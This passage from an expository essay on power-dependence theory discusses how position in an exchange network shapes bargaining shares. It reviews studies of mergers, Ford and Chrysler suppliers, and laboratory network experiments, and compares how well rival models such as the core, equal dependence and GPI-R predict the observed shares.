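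The theory became well known faster than researchers tested it. Davis and Cobb counted 3,334 citations of Pfeffer and Salancik's book by July 2008. In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) called the theory more of "an appealing metaphor" than a basis for research that could test it. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) noted similar complaints about the theory, including one from someone who helped develop it.

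Casciaro and Piskorski thought part of the trouble was that the theory's concept of *interdependence* mixed power imbalance with mutual dependence. They separated the two and studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mergers were more likely between industries that depended heavily on each other, and less likely when one industry depended much more on the other.

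This makes sense because a merger usually needs both sides to agree. In a lopsided relation, the weaker firm has the most to gain from absorbing its partner, but the stronger firm already gets good terms and has little reason to give them up. When both firms need each other badly, both have something to gain, and the weaker one has more means of overcoming its partner's reluctance. A researcher who combined imbalance and mutual dependence into one number could find no effect, because a rise in one would offset a rise in the other. But the study measures dependence between industries, and a firm in a dependent industry may have excellent alternatives of its own, so the results are weaker evidence about any particular pair of firms.

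Imbalance can also hurt the stronger party. Piskorski and Casciaro argued that people resent unequal terms and so deal less often and produce less together, and that this effect grows with mutual dependence. Suppose two firms could produce a surplus of $10 million, and the stronger one could take 70 per cent. If the weaker firm's resentment reduces the surplus to $6 million, the stronger one gets $4.2 million, less than the $5 million it would have got from an equal partner. Piskorski and Casciaro reported that profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction. The equal-dependence calculation cannot produce this result because it treats the surplus as fixed.

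### Ford, Chrysler and their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch (2007) measured dependence in individual relations between firms. After 37 interviews at Ford and Chrysler, they surveyed the buyers responsible for particular car parts and obtained usable data on 151 relations with 113 suppliers. To measure the car maker's dependence, they asked how costly it would be to switch suppliers, whether enough other suppliers existed and how much of the car maker's supply of the part came from the current supplier. Their measure of the supplier's dependence included the share of its sales that went to the car maker and whether losing that business would cause a financial crisis.

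A one-unit rise in the car maker's power advantage went with a fall of about 0.3 points in its performance on a seven-point scale, although they had expected a gain. They had also expected the car maker to do worse when the supplier had the advantage, but the supplier's advantage had no reliable effect. A one-unit rise in mutual dependence went with a gain of about 0.57 points, and this result changed little when they multiplied the two dependences instead of adding them. They also used a statistical method that allowed for performance affecting dependence, because buyers may give more business to suppliers who perform well.

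Gulati and Sytch suggest that car makers used their advantage to squeeze suppliers, which damaged the cooperation that made the relationship valuable. One manager told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run". In a later summary, Sytch and Gulati (2008) describe the dominant firm as taking a larger share of a rapidly shrinking pie. They explain the other surprising result by suggesting that small suppliers with an advantage over Ford or Chrysler may be too intimidated, or too short of money and managers' time, to use it. Mutual dependence seemed to help mainly because the firms worked together more closely and exchanged better information. It had no significant link with trust, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people who need each other become attached.

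Some of this may only reflect how they measured performance. Buyers rated each supplier's price, quality and service against the best alternative supplier, which is nearly the same comparison Emerson used to describe dependence. A car maker whose supplier is far better than any rival will rate it highly and also depend on it heavily. We should then expect high ratings to go with high mutual dependence, and low ratings to go with a power advantage for the car maker, even if neither side exploits the other. Allowing for influence in both directions does not remove this overlap, because the performance questions themselves measure something close to dependence.

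Heckathorn's objection also applies to these scales. Gulati and Sytch standardised the answers, so each firm's score shows how dependent it is compared with others on the same side of the market. A score of zero means that a supplier is about as dependent as the average supplier, or that a car maker is about as dependent as it is in an average relation. Equal scores therefore do not show that a supplier and a car maker need each other equally. Gulati and Sytch counted 72 relations in which the supplier had the advantage and 79 in which the car maker did, but standardised scores tend to produce a nearly even division whichever side is stronger. Some of the suppliers that seemed to hold back may therefore have had no advantage to use.

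### Reading power from prices

Economists have approached the same problem through prices. In *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade*, a working paper revised in July 2025, Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2023) model importers and exporters who negotiate prices in pairs. Both sides can have market power, and their relative bargaining power determines how much each side's market power affects the price. Using American import data, they find that US importers have disproportionate leverage over prices. They also report that the model accurately predicted how the Trump tariffs affected prices between particular pairs of firms, which is a harder test than fitting a correlation.

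The equal-dependence split leaves out bargaining power in this sense, because it always divides the remaining points in half. Suppose the alternatives are the same as before, but A gets 18 of the 24 points. She has taken 6 of the 8 points left after subtracting both alternatives. An economist could say that she had more bargaining power, perhaps because she was more patient. Someone who trusted the equal-dependence formula and saw only the shares would conclude that her alternative exceeded B's by 12 points, when the real difference was 8. We can therefore use the shares to measure the imbalance only if we have independent evidence of what each side could have got elsewhere.

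## How position in a network decides who has alternatives

A person's alternatives depend partly on the alternatives other people have. A second local employer gives a worker a good alternative only if that employer is hiring and cannot find someone cheaper. To judge how much she depends on her present employer, we therefore have to look at relationships that involve neither of them.

### Rivals and brokers

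Emerson distinguished two ways in which one relation can affect another. One is a *negative connection*, in which dealing in one relation means not dealing in the other. Suppose a café needs one delivery of eggs a day and could buy it from either of two farms. Because buying from one means not buying from the other, the farms are rivals, even if the farmers have never heard of each other.

A broker who buys wool from a shepherd and sells it to a mill cannot supply the mill until he has bought from the shepherd, and he has no reason to buy unless the mill wants wool. A deal in one relation makes a deal in the other more likely, so the connection between them is *positive*.

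Both the café and the broker stand between two other parties. The café can play the farms off against each other, but the broker can't do this with the shepherd and the mill, because he needs them both. He has power because they have no other way to trade with each other. If they could deal directly at an extra cost of $500 a year in transport and trouble, he could take at most $500 a year from the two of them combined before they cut him out.

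A connection can change even if everybody keeps the same partners. If the café becomes busy enough to need all the eggs both farms can produce, the farms stop being rivals. Experimenters usually rule this out by letting each participant make only one deal per round, which makes the connections negative. Neuhofer and colleagues note that few models make predictions for positively connected networks, and that most experimenters have therefore studied negative ones. They also use "positive" more broadly than the wool example suggests, for any network in which people may deal with several partners in a round and one deal does not affect another. This would include a dentist with enough free appointments for all her patients, although she is not a broker between them. Most of the experimental evidence on position comes from networks of rivals, so we should be careful about applying it to brokers.

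### The effect of other people's relations

Suppose a restaurant needs one catch of fish a day and values it at $240. Two boats each bring in one catch a day and have no other buyer. Unsold fish rots, so each skipper would rather accept a low price than sell nothing. The restaurant can use each boat's offer to push down the other's, and the price could fall close to zero.

A hotel along the coast then agrees to pay the first boat $150 for every catch. The first skipper will no longer sell to the restaurant for less than that. The second skipper still has only one customer, but replacing him would now cost the restaurant $150. He could therefore charge almost $150 without losing the sale. The equal-dependence split puts his price at $75, because at that price the restaurant would lose $75 by switching boats and he would lose $75 by not selling.

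The second skipper may not know that the hotel exists. It is three links away from him, since it deals with the first boat, which deals with the restaurant, which deals with him. He has the same fish and the same customer as before, but he now has a good deal of power over the restaurant, where he had almost none. He has this power even if he never uses it. If he asks for a higher price, the restaurant will now pay it, and he may credit his skill at bargaining.

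This kind of influence makes it risky to measure dependence by asking people about their own situation. The second skipper would correctly report that he has one customer and no alternative, but he would have said the same before the hotel came along.

### Equal numbers of partners, unequal shares

Cook and Emerson reported an early laboratory test of these ideas in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). They compared two kinds of four-person network, and in both, everyone had the same number of possible partners. All deals were equally valuable in the balanced kind, but in the unbalanced kind, deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the others.

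Suppose, for illustration, that the central person and a partner have 24 points to divide, while any two of the others have 8. Two of the others who split evenly would get 4 each, so someone who turns the central person down can expect about 4 points. The central person can turn to another partner and still have 24 points to divide. She can therefore press for as much as 20 points, because her partner would still get 4, which is no worse than elsewhere.

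The results matched this reasoning. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, the gap between the central person's earnings and the others' became very small in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. The number of alternatives cannot explain the difference, because everybody had the same number in both kinds of network.

Neuhofer and colleagues describe the experiment as one that varied value, but it is better evidence about the quality of alternatives. A larger pool gives both bargainers more to gain. The central person has an advantage because, if a deal fails, she can fall back on another large pool, while her partner can only fall back on a small one. Evidence for Emerson's claim about value is still missing. To test that claim separately, an experimenter would have to make one side want the deal more and leave both sides' alternatives unchanged.

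Cook and Emerson also examined two things that might stop people from using their power, one of which was fairness. When participants learned of each other's profits, those in the strong position used their advantage less. Their alternatives were the same as before, so their power in Emerson's sense had not fallen.

The other was commitment to a particular partner, which also held back power use. A person with several possible partners gets good terms by being willing to switch. If she always returns to the same partner, he doesn't have to outbid anyone. Lawler and Yoon later argued that commitment grows more readily where power is more equal. If they are right, commitment will be weakest in lopsided relations, where the weaker party most needs any protection it might offer.

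### The five-person line

The strong person in the unbalanced network was also at its centre, so the experiment could not show whether she did well because everything valuable passed through her position or because her partners had poor alternatives. Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi distinguished between these explanations in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983) by choosing a network in which power-dependence theory predicts that the person in the middle will be weak.

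They arranged five people so that the valuable deals formed a line:

F₁ – E₁ – D – E₂ – F₂

Each linked pair in this line had a pool of 24 points to divide. An F who did not deal with the neighbouring E could still make a deal, but only from a pool of 8 points. Participants could see only their own options. D, for example, could see two possible partners and the 24 points to divide with either one, but not that each partner could deal with an F instead.

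Network researchers often measure a person's importance by *centrality*. The simplest way is to count the person's partners. Another is to add up the steps from that person to everyone else, where a lower total means a more central position. A third is to count the pairs of other people who can reach each other only through that person. The table applies all three measures to the 24-point links and also shows the most that each position should be able to get from a deal, according to power-dependence reasoning.

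| Position | Partners | Total steps to the other four | Pairs it lies between | Theoretical limit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| F | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

D is the most central person by the second and third measures, and ties with the two Es by the first. If centrality gave people power, D should do at least as well as anyone else, but power-dependence reasoning implies that he should do as badly as the people at the ends.

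The argument for this starts with the people at the ends of the line. If F refuses to deal with E, he can split an 8-point pool evenly with somebody else, so he will not accept less than 4 points from E. He has no better option, so E can get as much as 20 of the 24 points they have to divide.

Each E can get 20 points from her own F, so neither has a reason to accept less from D. D can threaten to leave one E for the other, but this does not help him, because the other will also want 20 points. He has to give 20 points to one of them, and he keeps 4.

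E and D are equally dependent on each other when E gets 20 points and D gets 4. Neither would lose points if the other walked away, because E could get 20 from an F and D could get 4 from the other E.

The experiment supported this reasoning. The Es did better than D, even though D was in the middle of the network. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a central position is itself a source of power. Participants did not need to understand the network for this to happen, since each could see only their own part of it.

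The limit also shows how much D's position depends on deals he has no part in. Suppose an F who does not deal with an E has a pool of *p* points available instead of 8. An even split gives F *p*/2, so E can demand at most 24 − *p*/2 from him. She will demand the same from D, which leaves D with *p*/2. If *p* is 16, D should get 8 points instead of 4. If it is 24, he should get 12, and nobody in the network has an advantage. D's own links are worth 24 points throughout. He gains because the Fs have become harder to exploit, which makes them less attractive alternatives for the Es.

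The Fs' weaker option limits what the Es can demand even if the Fs never use it. Without it, the Fs would have nothing to fall back on, and the Es could demand almost all of the 24 points from everyone. But if every F always dealt with an E, an observer would see no 8-point deals and might conclude that the option was irrelevant. A record of who deals with whom can therefore leave out relations that affect the terms of every deal.

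### How participants learn their strength

Calculating the limit assumes that people can follow a chain of reasoning across the whole network, but participants who could see only their own options could not have done this. They could have reached similar terms in a much simpler way.

Every 24-point link in the line includes exactly one E. Since each person can make only one deal per round, there can be at most two 24-point deals, one for each E. D and the two Fs compete for these deals, so at least one of them goes without one in every round.

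Suppose everybody begins by offering an even split, and both Es deal with their Fs. D is left out, so in the next round he offers one of the Es 13 points. She accepts, which leaves her F out of the 24-point deals, so he has to offer her 14 to win her back. Whoever is left out has a reason to offer more, so the Es can refuse terms they used to accept. The offers stop rising at about 20 points, because an F would then do as well from his 8-point pool as from dealing with an E.

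*Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* (Skvoretz and Zhang, 1997) points out that leading theories of power in exchange networks assume that people who are consistently included raise their demands and people who are consistently excluded lower them. In these theories, a person's position in the network affects their share of the points through these changes in demands. If excluded people did not lower their demands, the same network could produce equal shares for a long time.

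People who are left out might not raise their offers. D might think that an E who rejected an even split was being unreasonable, and refuse to reward her with a better one. He might also decide that being left out was bad luck and wait for his turn. If the three people competing for the Es could communicate and trusted each other, they could agree to take turns being left out and insist on 12 points whenever they dealt. The assumption holds only if each of them responds to exclusion separately.

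Exclusion may also have less effect in reciprocal exchange, because a person who does favours cannot make a better offer conditional on acceptance.

### Larger networks

Cook and her colleagues used computer simulations to extend their argument to networks too large for the laboratory. The simulations again gave the advantage to positions whose partners had poor alternatives, rather than to central positions as such. They are weaker evidence than the experiment because simulated bargainers, like those in Bonacich's demonstration, only follow the programmer's rules. Such a simulation can show that a simple rule is enough to produce unequal shares in a large network, but not that people follow that rule.

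Some larger networks are simple enough to work out without a computer. Suppose D has three partners instead of two, and each of these Es also has two Fs who can deal only with her. Seven people, D and the six Fs, now compete for three Es. D is still at the centre of the network, but his extra partner adds little to his power because she is in at least as much demand as the others.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the middle of a network is always weak. Return to the five-person line, and suppose that each F acquires a new partner, G, who can deal with nobody else:

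G₁ – F₁ – E₁ – D – E₂ – F₂ – G₂

The Gs are now at the ends and have no other partners. Each F can get nearly all of the 24 points from his G, so he will not accept less from his E. The Es no longer have a partner who will settle for little, so each has to make generous offers to an F or to D. D's two partners used to demand a large share of the points, but now they are eager to deal with him.

Counting the possible deals gives the same answer. Every 24-point link in the longer line includes either D or one of the Fs, so at most three deals are possible, and the two Gs and two Es compete for them. D's theoretical limit has risen from 4 points to almost 24 because of the Gs, who are three links away from him. He still has the same two partners and the same pools to divide.

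D is in the middle of both lines, where he has two partners and is the most central person by the step and pair measures. Measures of centrality therefore don't show that he is weak in one line and strong in the other. They count every additional connection as an advantage to the people it brings closer together, which is reasonable if the connections carry news or introductions that people can pass on. In a network of rivals, my partner's new connection may be bad for me because it gives her an alternative to me, but a further connection beyond that one may be good for me because her new partner can then demand more from her.

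We should not expect such complete reversals very often in real networks. The argument assumes that everyone in the line makes one deal per round and will switch partners for a single point. If E₁ is loyal to F₁, or if G₁ would rather get nothing than accept a humiliating share, the effect may never reach D. Each additional link is another place where the effect can stop, so distant relations should usually matter less than near ones.

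### What an alternative is worth

The experiments make Emerson's idea of availability more precise. D and E each have two partners with 24 points to divide, so counting alternatives scores them equally. They differ in how much they would have to offer those alternative partners. To win a partner away from somebody else, a person must offer at least as much as the partner can already get. When the pool is fixed, an alternative partner is therefore worth the size of the pool minus what that partner could get from others.

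In the five-person line, D's alternative to one E is the other E, who can get 20 points from her F and so is worth 24 − 20 = 4 points to D. If E₁ is dealing with F₁, her alternative is D, who can get 4 points from E₂ and so is worth 24 − 4 = 20 points to E₁. The two alternatives have the same label on the screen, but E₁'s is worth five times as much as D's.

The same correction applies outside the laboratory. Suppose a dental hygienist could apply to three other practices, each of which has a dozen suitable applicants. Her colleague wants a different kind of post, offered by only one other practice, which has been trying to fill it for a year. The colleague can probably leave on much better terms, because her one alternative needs her and has nobody else to choose. A researcher who only counts possible employers will miss this and conclude that the first hygienist is less dependent on her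 current job.

A survey can easily miss how other customers' demand limits a buyer's alternatives. Gulati and Sytch asked buyers at Ford and Chrysler whether enough other suppliers existed for a part. A buyer who counts only the firms that make the part may say yes even if all of them have full order books, while another buyer in the same market may consider the full order books and say no. A better question would be how much the car maker would have to pay one of those firms to take on the work, since the answer would reflect other customers' demand.

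The researcher could also collect data on the rivals directly, for example by comparing the number of vacancies for hygienists with the number of hygienists looking for work. This ratio is better than a count of employers, but it assumes that everybody can deal with everybody else. In the five-person line, the overall ratio is three people to two places, but D is weak because each of his partners can turn to an F instead. If both Fs lost their links to the Es, there would be one D for two Es, and he would become the strong one.

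A complete calculation is harder still. To know what an alternative partner is worth to D, we need to know what that partner could get from F, which depends on what F could get elsewhere, and so on through the network. We therefore have to work out everyone's alternatives together. The researcher must also decide where the network ends, which can affect the result. A researcher who studied the seven-person line but left out the two Gs, perhaps because neither had ever dealt with D or an E, would conclude that D was one of the weakest people in the network.

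## Rival ways of computing power from a network, and how they scored

Working out everyone's alternatives together is difficult even for four people. Suppose they are in a line, A – B – C – D, where each linked pair has 24 points to divide and each person can make one deal per round. What B can demand from A depends on what C would accept from B. C will want at least what she can get from D, but that depends on what B would accept from her, so the reasoning is circular and doesn't produce a number.

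A researcher also has to know which deals will happen. In this line, either each inner person deals with the neighbouring end, or B and C deal with each other and both ends get nothing. As networks grow, the list of possible deals soon becomes too long to manage. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, put the practical limit of several exact methods at roughly 12 people. Their example is a calculation that doubles in length with each person added and takes over a million steps for 20 people.

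Researchers have proposed many ways around these difficulties. The proposals differ most in how to value a bargainer's alternatives when somebody has to go without a deal.

### Counting paths

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton devised the *graph-theoretic power index* in 1988, as part of a critique of power-dependence theory. It uses only the diagram of who can deal with whom. Starting from one person, we trace paths outwards that have nobody in common except that person, and count them by length. If m₁ is the number of paths one link long, m₂ the number two links long and so on, the formula, as given in the online encyclopedia Centrality Zoo, is:

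index = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ − m₄ + …

The signs alternate because, as with the skippers and the hotel, my position weakens if my partner has another partner and strengthens if that other partner has someone else to deal with.

In a line of three, B – A – C, A has two one-link paths and none longer, so her index is 2. B has a one-link path to A and a two-link path to C, so his index is 1 − 1 = 0. C's index is also 0, so A should have the advantage.

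In the line of four, A's index is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. B has two neighbours and one two-link path, to D, so her index is 2 − 1 = 1. The line is symmetrical, so all four have an index of 1, and by this measure nobody has an advantage.

The index also works in the case where the centrality measures failed. D, in the middle of the five-person line, has an index of 2 − 2 = 0, while each E has 2. When a G is added to each end of the line, D's index rises to 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. But the index is not measured in points, so the method can rank positions without predicting the terms of a deal.

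### Equal dependence in a network

Cook and Yamagishi extended the equal-dependence split to whole networks in 1992. Their procedure starts with an assumed set of deals, finds the best offer each person could get from someone else at the current shares, and adjusts the shares until both people in each deal gain equally over their best alternatives.

For the line of four, assume that A deals with B and C deals with D, and let each inner person get *x* points. If B leaves A, she has to offer C at least *x*, so her alternative is worth 24 − *x*. A has nobody else and would get nothing. Equal gains then require:

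*x* − (24 − *x*) = (24 − *x*) − 0

*x* = 16

Each inner person should therefore get 16 points and each end 8. Bonacich (2011), in *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks*, uses the same shares for this line and notes that the procedure applies an existing idea from game theory, the *kernel*. In the line of three, whichever end misses out would accept almost anything next time, so the middle person should get nearly all 24 points.

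The procedure does not work for every network. If three people are all linked to each other and only two can deal, the third can always offer one of them slightly more, so no division is stable. In a *balanced outcome*, nobody can do better by switching partners, and both members of each dealing pair gain equally. According to *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos showed that a balanced outcome always exists if every link runs between two sides, such as buyers and sellers. Other networks may have none, and some have several, so the researcher has no unique prediction.

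### The core

Elisa Bienenstock and Phillip Bonacich proposed a different solution, the *core*, which comes from game theory. It consists of all the outcomes that no group of people could improve on by dealing among themselves. In the line of three, A and B can make 24 points together, and so can A and C, but all three can make only 24 in total. An outcome in the core must therefore give A and B 24 together, which leaves nothing for C. By the same argument B gets nothing, so A gets all 24.

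In the line of four, the core requires each end and its neighbour to share 24 points, and B and C to get at least 24 between them, since otherwise they would deal with each other. An even split meets these conditions, but so does giving each inner person 16 points, or giving one of them 24 and the other nothing. The core therefore rules out some outcomes but does not determine whether the inner positions have an advantage.

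Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, objected that this calculation treats each round as if it were the only one. Over many rounds, the two people at the ends of the three-person line could take turns sitting out. The middle person would then have only one possible partner in each round, and any division of the 24 points could be stable. Whitmeyer concluded that the network constrains the distribution of power less than researchers had supposed, and that people's strategies determine the rest.

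His argument matters more outside the laboratory than in it, because participants in the standard experiment have no way to agree on turns. Bonacich (1998), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Strategies in Exchange Networks*, points out that most of the results come from undergraduates who are new to the situation. Car companies that sell to the same customers resemble the two ends, and they avoid undercutting each other by following a price leader, even though an enforceable agreement would be illegal.

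### Allowing for the chance of exclusion

The sociologist Noah Friedkin's *expected value theory* starts from the possible combinations of deals. We give each combination a probability, predict what everybody would get in it, and average the results. People prefer the relations that give them the most, so the predicted shares change the probabilities, and we repeat the calculation until the results stop changing. For the five-person line without the 8-point pools, Borch and Girard report that the theory predicts each end person will make a deal in 71 per cent of rounds and the middle person in 58 per cent.

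Skvoretz and Willer proposed *exchange-resistance theory*. In this theory, a person resists an offer more the further it falls short of her best hope and the closer it is to what she expects if talks fail. Two bargainers should agree where their resistance is equal. A person who is likely to go without a deal expects less, so she resists less.

A later version of the theory, known as GPI-R, calculates these expectations from each person's chance of making a deal. Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, applies this method to the line of four. If B and C each approach one of their two partners at random, they approach each other one time in four, and the ends go without a deal only when that happens. The ends therefore have a 0.75 chance of a deal, while B and C are certain of one.

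The model sets what a person expects if talks fail at half the pool times this chance. That makes 12 points for B and 9 for A. Each person's best hope is 12 points higher, which makes 24 and 21. If B gets *x*, equal resistance requires:

(24 − *x*) / (*x* − 12) = (21 − (24 − *x*)) / ((24 − *x*) − 9)

*x* = 13.5

If B gets 13.5 points and A gets 10.5, each falls 10.5 points short of their best hope and gets 1.5 more than they expect without a deal, so neither has more reason than the other to hold out.

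The arithmetic is closer to Emerson's than the vocabulary suggests. Because both best hopes are the same distance above what each person expects if talks fail, equal resistance comes to the same thing as equal gains. We can get 13.5 from the two-party split simply by entering alternatives of 12 and 9:

(24 + 12 − 9) / 2 = 13.5

Cook and Yamagishi's procedure enters 8 and 0 instead:

(24 + 8 − 0) / 2 = 16

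The two theories therefore divide the points between a pair in the same way once the alternatives are known, but they value those alternatives differently. In power-dependence theory, A's alternative is what he could actually get this round if he refused B, which is nothing. In GPI-R, it is what someone in his position can usually expect, though expecting 9 points may be unrealistic for a person who has no other partner.

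### Strong and weak power

Borch and Girard ran bargaining experiments on several lines, and Emanuelson analysed a larger set of results for the line of four. The table compares the observed shares of the 24 points with the predictions, and it uses the one-round version of the core. The three-person figure is Borch and Girard's summary of earlier research.

| Position | Index for this person and partner | Core | Equal dependence | Observed |
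|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the three-person line | 2 and 0 | 24 | nearly 24 | about 23 |
| Inner position of the four-person line, dealing with an end | 1 and 1 | 0 to 24 | 16 | 13.6 (Emanuelson); 14.1 for first deals (Borch and Girard) |
| Second position in the five-person line, without the 8-point pools | 2 and 0 | 24 | nearly 24 | 17.5 for first deals |

In the line of three, all the predictions are about right. In the line of four, the inner people get more than the ends, which the index does not predict, but less than equal dependence predicts. An even split would be about 1.6 points off Emanuelson's average, and the equal-dependence prediction is 2.4 points off.

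Researchers responded by distinguishing *strong-power* from *weak-power* networks. By the definition Emanuelson uses, a strong-power network has two types of position. People in high-power positions always get a deal, people in low-power positions can deal only with them, and at least one low-power person must go without a deal in every round. The line of three fits this definition. In an equal-power network, everybody has the same chance of making a deal. Any other network is a weak-power one. The line of four is weak-power because the people at the ends are sometimes left without a deal but don't have to be.

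The index turned out to be unreliable for classifying networks as strong or weak. A grant summary in the database Grantome, for research by Skvoretz, Willer, Lovaglia and Markovsky, mentions a problem in the part of their own theory that uses the index this way.

### How exclusion produces concessions

*Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* (Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky, 1997) tested the usual assumption about how bargainers respond to deals and exclusion. Participants lowered their demands significantly more after being excluded than they raised them after making a deal.

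Bonacich's simulations use a common rule under which a person raises his offer by two points after missing out and lowers it by one after making a deal. This asymmetry can have a large effect. If B and C, at the two ends of the three-person line, both start by offering 12 points, the middle person can deal with either, since she takes the better offer and the two are tied. Say she deals with B, who lowers his next offer to 11, while C raises his to 14. She then deals with C, who lowers his to 13, while B raises his to 13. Both offers have gone up by a point in two rounds, and they will keep climbing.

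If the people at the ends each raised or lowered their offers by one point at a time, the offers would go from 12 and 12 to 11 and 13, then back to 12 and 12. One of them would still miss out each round, but the person in the middle would gain very little from this unless she also raised her demands.

In the line of four, B and C have less reason to deal with each other as the ends offer more, so the ends miss out less often and can lower their offers again. Lower offers make B and C more attractive to each other, which puts pressure on the ends to offer more again. The terms can therefore settle at a moderate advantage for B and C, well short of what the middle person gets in the line of three.

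Thye and colleagues also found that people with several possible partners demanded more from whoever they had just dealt with, but not from those they had passed over. This gives an excluded partner a chance to make the next deal. A strong person who switches between two partners this way keeps both at risk of exclusion without needing a plan to play them off against each other.

### The contests

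In *Exclusion and Power* (1993), Skvoretz and Willer compared the core, equal dependence, expected value theory and their own exchange-resistance theory. They ran experiments on six networks of up to six people, and in four of the networks each person could make only one deal per round. Exchange-resistance theory predicted the shares best.

Two years later, Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues (1995), in *Negotiated exchanges in social networks*, tested the same theories together with GPI-R and a variant called GPI-RD. The variant also counts each person's partners, on the assumption that others expect someone with more partners to bargain harder. GPI-RD gave the most accurate predictions, but the comparison covered only four networks.

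Emanuelson repeated the comparison between GPI-R and GPI-RD with eight weak-power networks, five of which had not appeared in earlier published tests. She added a third version, GPI-l*2, which squares each person's chance of making a deal. The participants were undergraduates who sat in separate rooms, could see the whole network and everybody's payoffs, and were paid according to their earnings. They moved to a new position after each period so that nobody kept the best one.

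This time GPI-R did best. Its predictions missed the observed shares by an average of 0.49 points out of 24, with each deal weighted by how often it should occur. GPI-RD missed by 1.11 and GPI-l*2 by 1.19. Of three comparisons between people who were equally sure of a deal but had different numbers of partners, only one showed the expected advantage for the person with more partners.

These errors are small, but most of the inequalities were small too. Predicting 12 points for everybody gives a simple average error of about 1.6 points over the twelve relations Emanuelson reports. GPI-RD and GPI-l*2 improve only modestly on that rule, which ignores the network, while GPI-R cuts the rule's error by about two-thirds. But GPI-R did worst of the three in a network where two central people could each make two deals. It predicted 13.3 points for them, and they got 15.3.

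Emanuelson also cites Peter Burke's 1997 comparison of eight models, in which GPI-R again had a smaller error than GPI-RD, 1.6 points compared with 2.1. A ranking can evidently change when researchers add a few networks, so we should not give much weight to a difference of one or two places.

The largest contest came in 2008, when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories. Neuhofer and colleagues report that GPI-R came first and equal dependence ninth. A theory that predicted an even split for every deal would have been off by an average of 1.28 points and placed just below the middle, ahead of equal dependence.

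Willer took part in all three contests that ranked a resistance model first. This is a reason for caution, since the people who design a contest choose the networks and the scoring. In a grant summary, also in Grantome, supporters of expected value theory call their own model the most accurate available, provided the researcher supplies the observed frequencies of the different combinations of deals. Those frequencies are part of the outcome, so the model has an easier task than one that must predict all of it.

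### When one deal changes the next

Most of these theories treat all the deals in a round as simultaneous, but people close them one after another. In the line of four, once C and D have agreed, A and B can deal only with each other, so B can no longer threaten to leave. In 2008, Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt built a sequential version of power-dependence theory to account for this. As Neuhofer and colleagues explain, people who might lose their advantage if others deal first should accept more equal terms now.

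Borch and Girard's results fit the idea. In the four-person line, the inner people averaged 14.1 points in first deals but 12.5 when they dealt as the remaining pair. In the five-person line, a person in the second position still had two possible partners if the pair at the far end dealt first, and people in this situation averaged 18.8 points. If the middle person dealt first with somebody else, she could deal only with the person at the end next to her, and the average was 13.9. The difference between first deals and deals with the last remaining partner was statistically significant in the five-person line, although only 12 groups took part.

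Equal dependence predicts too much inequality in these lines partly because it assumes B's threat to leave stays equally good throughout the round. C may deal with D before B asks, leaving B without the 8 points she was supposed to fall back on. A sensible B would settle for less than 16 to avoid that risk.

The seven-person line shows how far a theoretical limit can be from what people get. The two Fs always have a G to deal with, and equal dependence predicts that they will get nearly 24 points, but people in these positions averaged 16.4 in first deals. Equal dependence also predicts nearly 24 for D, though he is left without a deal if both Es deal with their Fs before he reaches an agreement. Expected value theory puts the chance of this at about 5 per cent.

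### Thirty-six people at once

Michael Kearns's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested some of these ideas in much larger networks. Chakraborty and colleagues had 36 people bargain at the same time over $2 on each link, with 60 seconds to close their deals. They tested 18 arrangements of links and deal limits, three times each.

The participants closed 1,271 deals and split the money exactly evenly in 423 of them. The average split was about 60 to 40. People did better if they had more possible partners and worse if their partners had more, as a theory based on alternatives would predict.

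One network contained two sets of people who each had six partners, and each of those partners had seven. The screen showed participants how many partners their own partners had, so the two positions looked the same to them. In one set, the partners could also deal with people who had no other partners. Members of that set averaged 35 per cent of the money in each deal, while members of the other set averaged 57 per cent. This supports the claim that distant relations affect bargaining in networks much larger than a five-person line.

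The limits on deals also mattered. In a network where everybody had four neighbours, some people could close three deals and others only one. When the two kinds dealt with each other, those limited to one deal got 57 per cent. A person who can make three deals needs more partners, so her partners run less risk of being left out.

Equal dependence predicted the most lopsided deals poorly. According to the theory, someone with at least two partners who can deal only with her should get almost everything. In the networks where each person could make only one deal, this implied at least 30 divisions of 98 to 2 or more extreme, but Chakraborty and colleagues found six.

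Participants also lost money through refusals. They failed to collect 7.9 per cent of what was available, and more than half of this loss came from pairs who could still have made a deal but did not agree on terms. The equal-dependence calculation does not account for someone who would rather get nothing than accept 2 per cent.

### What ninth place refutes

The contests give good reason to reject Cook and Yamagishi's procedure for predicting exact shares in weak-power networks. In the examples here, whenever it errs, it predicts too much inequality. Willer's part in the contests cannot fully explain the procedure's poor results, because Kearns's group had no theory of its own among the ten and its results support the same conclusion.

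For the Stem and the line of four, equal dependence correctly predicts who has the advantage and which advantage is larger, but it overstates both. In the Stem, one of Emanuelson's networks, A can deal only with B, while B, C and D can all deal with each other. C and D are in matching positions and should split their 24-point pool evenly, so B could get 12 points by luring one of them away. A has no alternative. Equal dependence therefore gives B (24 + 12 − 0) / 2 = 18 points, compared with 16 for an inner person in the line of four. People in these positions averaged 14.4 and 13.6 points, respectively.

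The theories also nearly always classify networks in the same way. Van Assen (2003) applied simplified versions of power-dependence and exchange-resistance theory to all 142,660 exchange networks of up to nine people, and both gave the same classification (equal, weak or strong power) for all but 301. Only 4 per cent of the networks were strong-power, compared with 43 per cent of the 51 that researchers had studied. Equal dependence is most likely to be accurate in strong-power networks, such as the line of three, so testing it on the usual networks probably makes it look more accurate than it would be across all networks.

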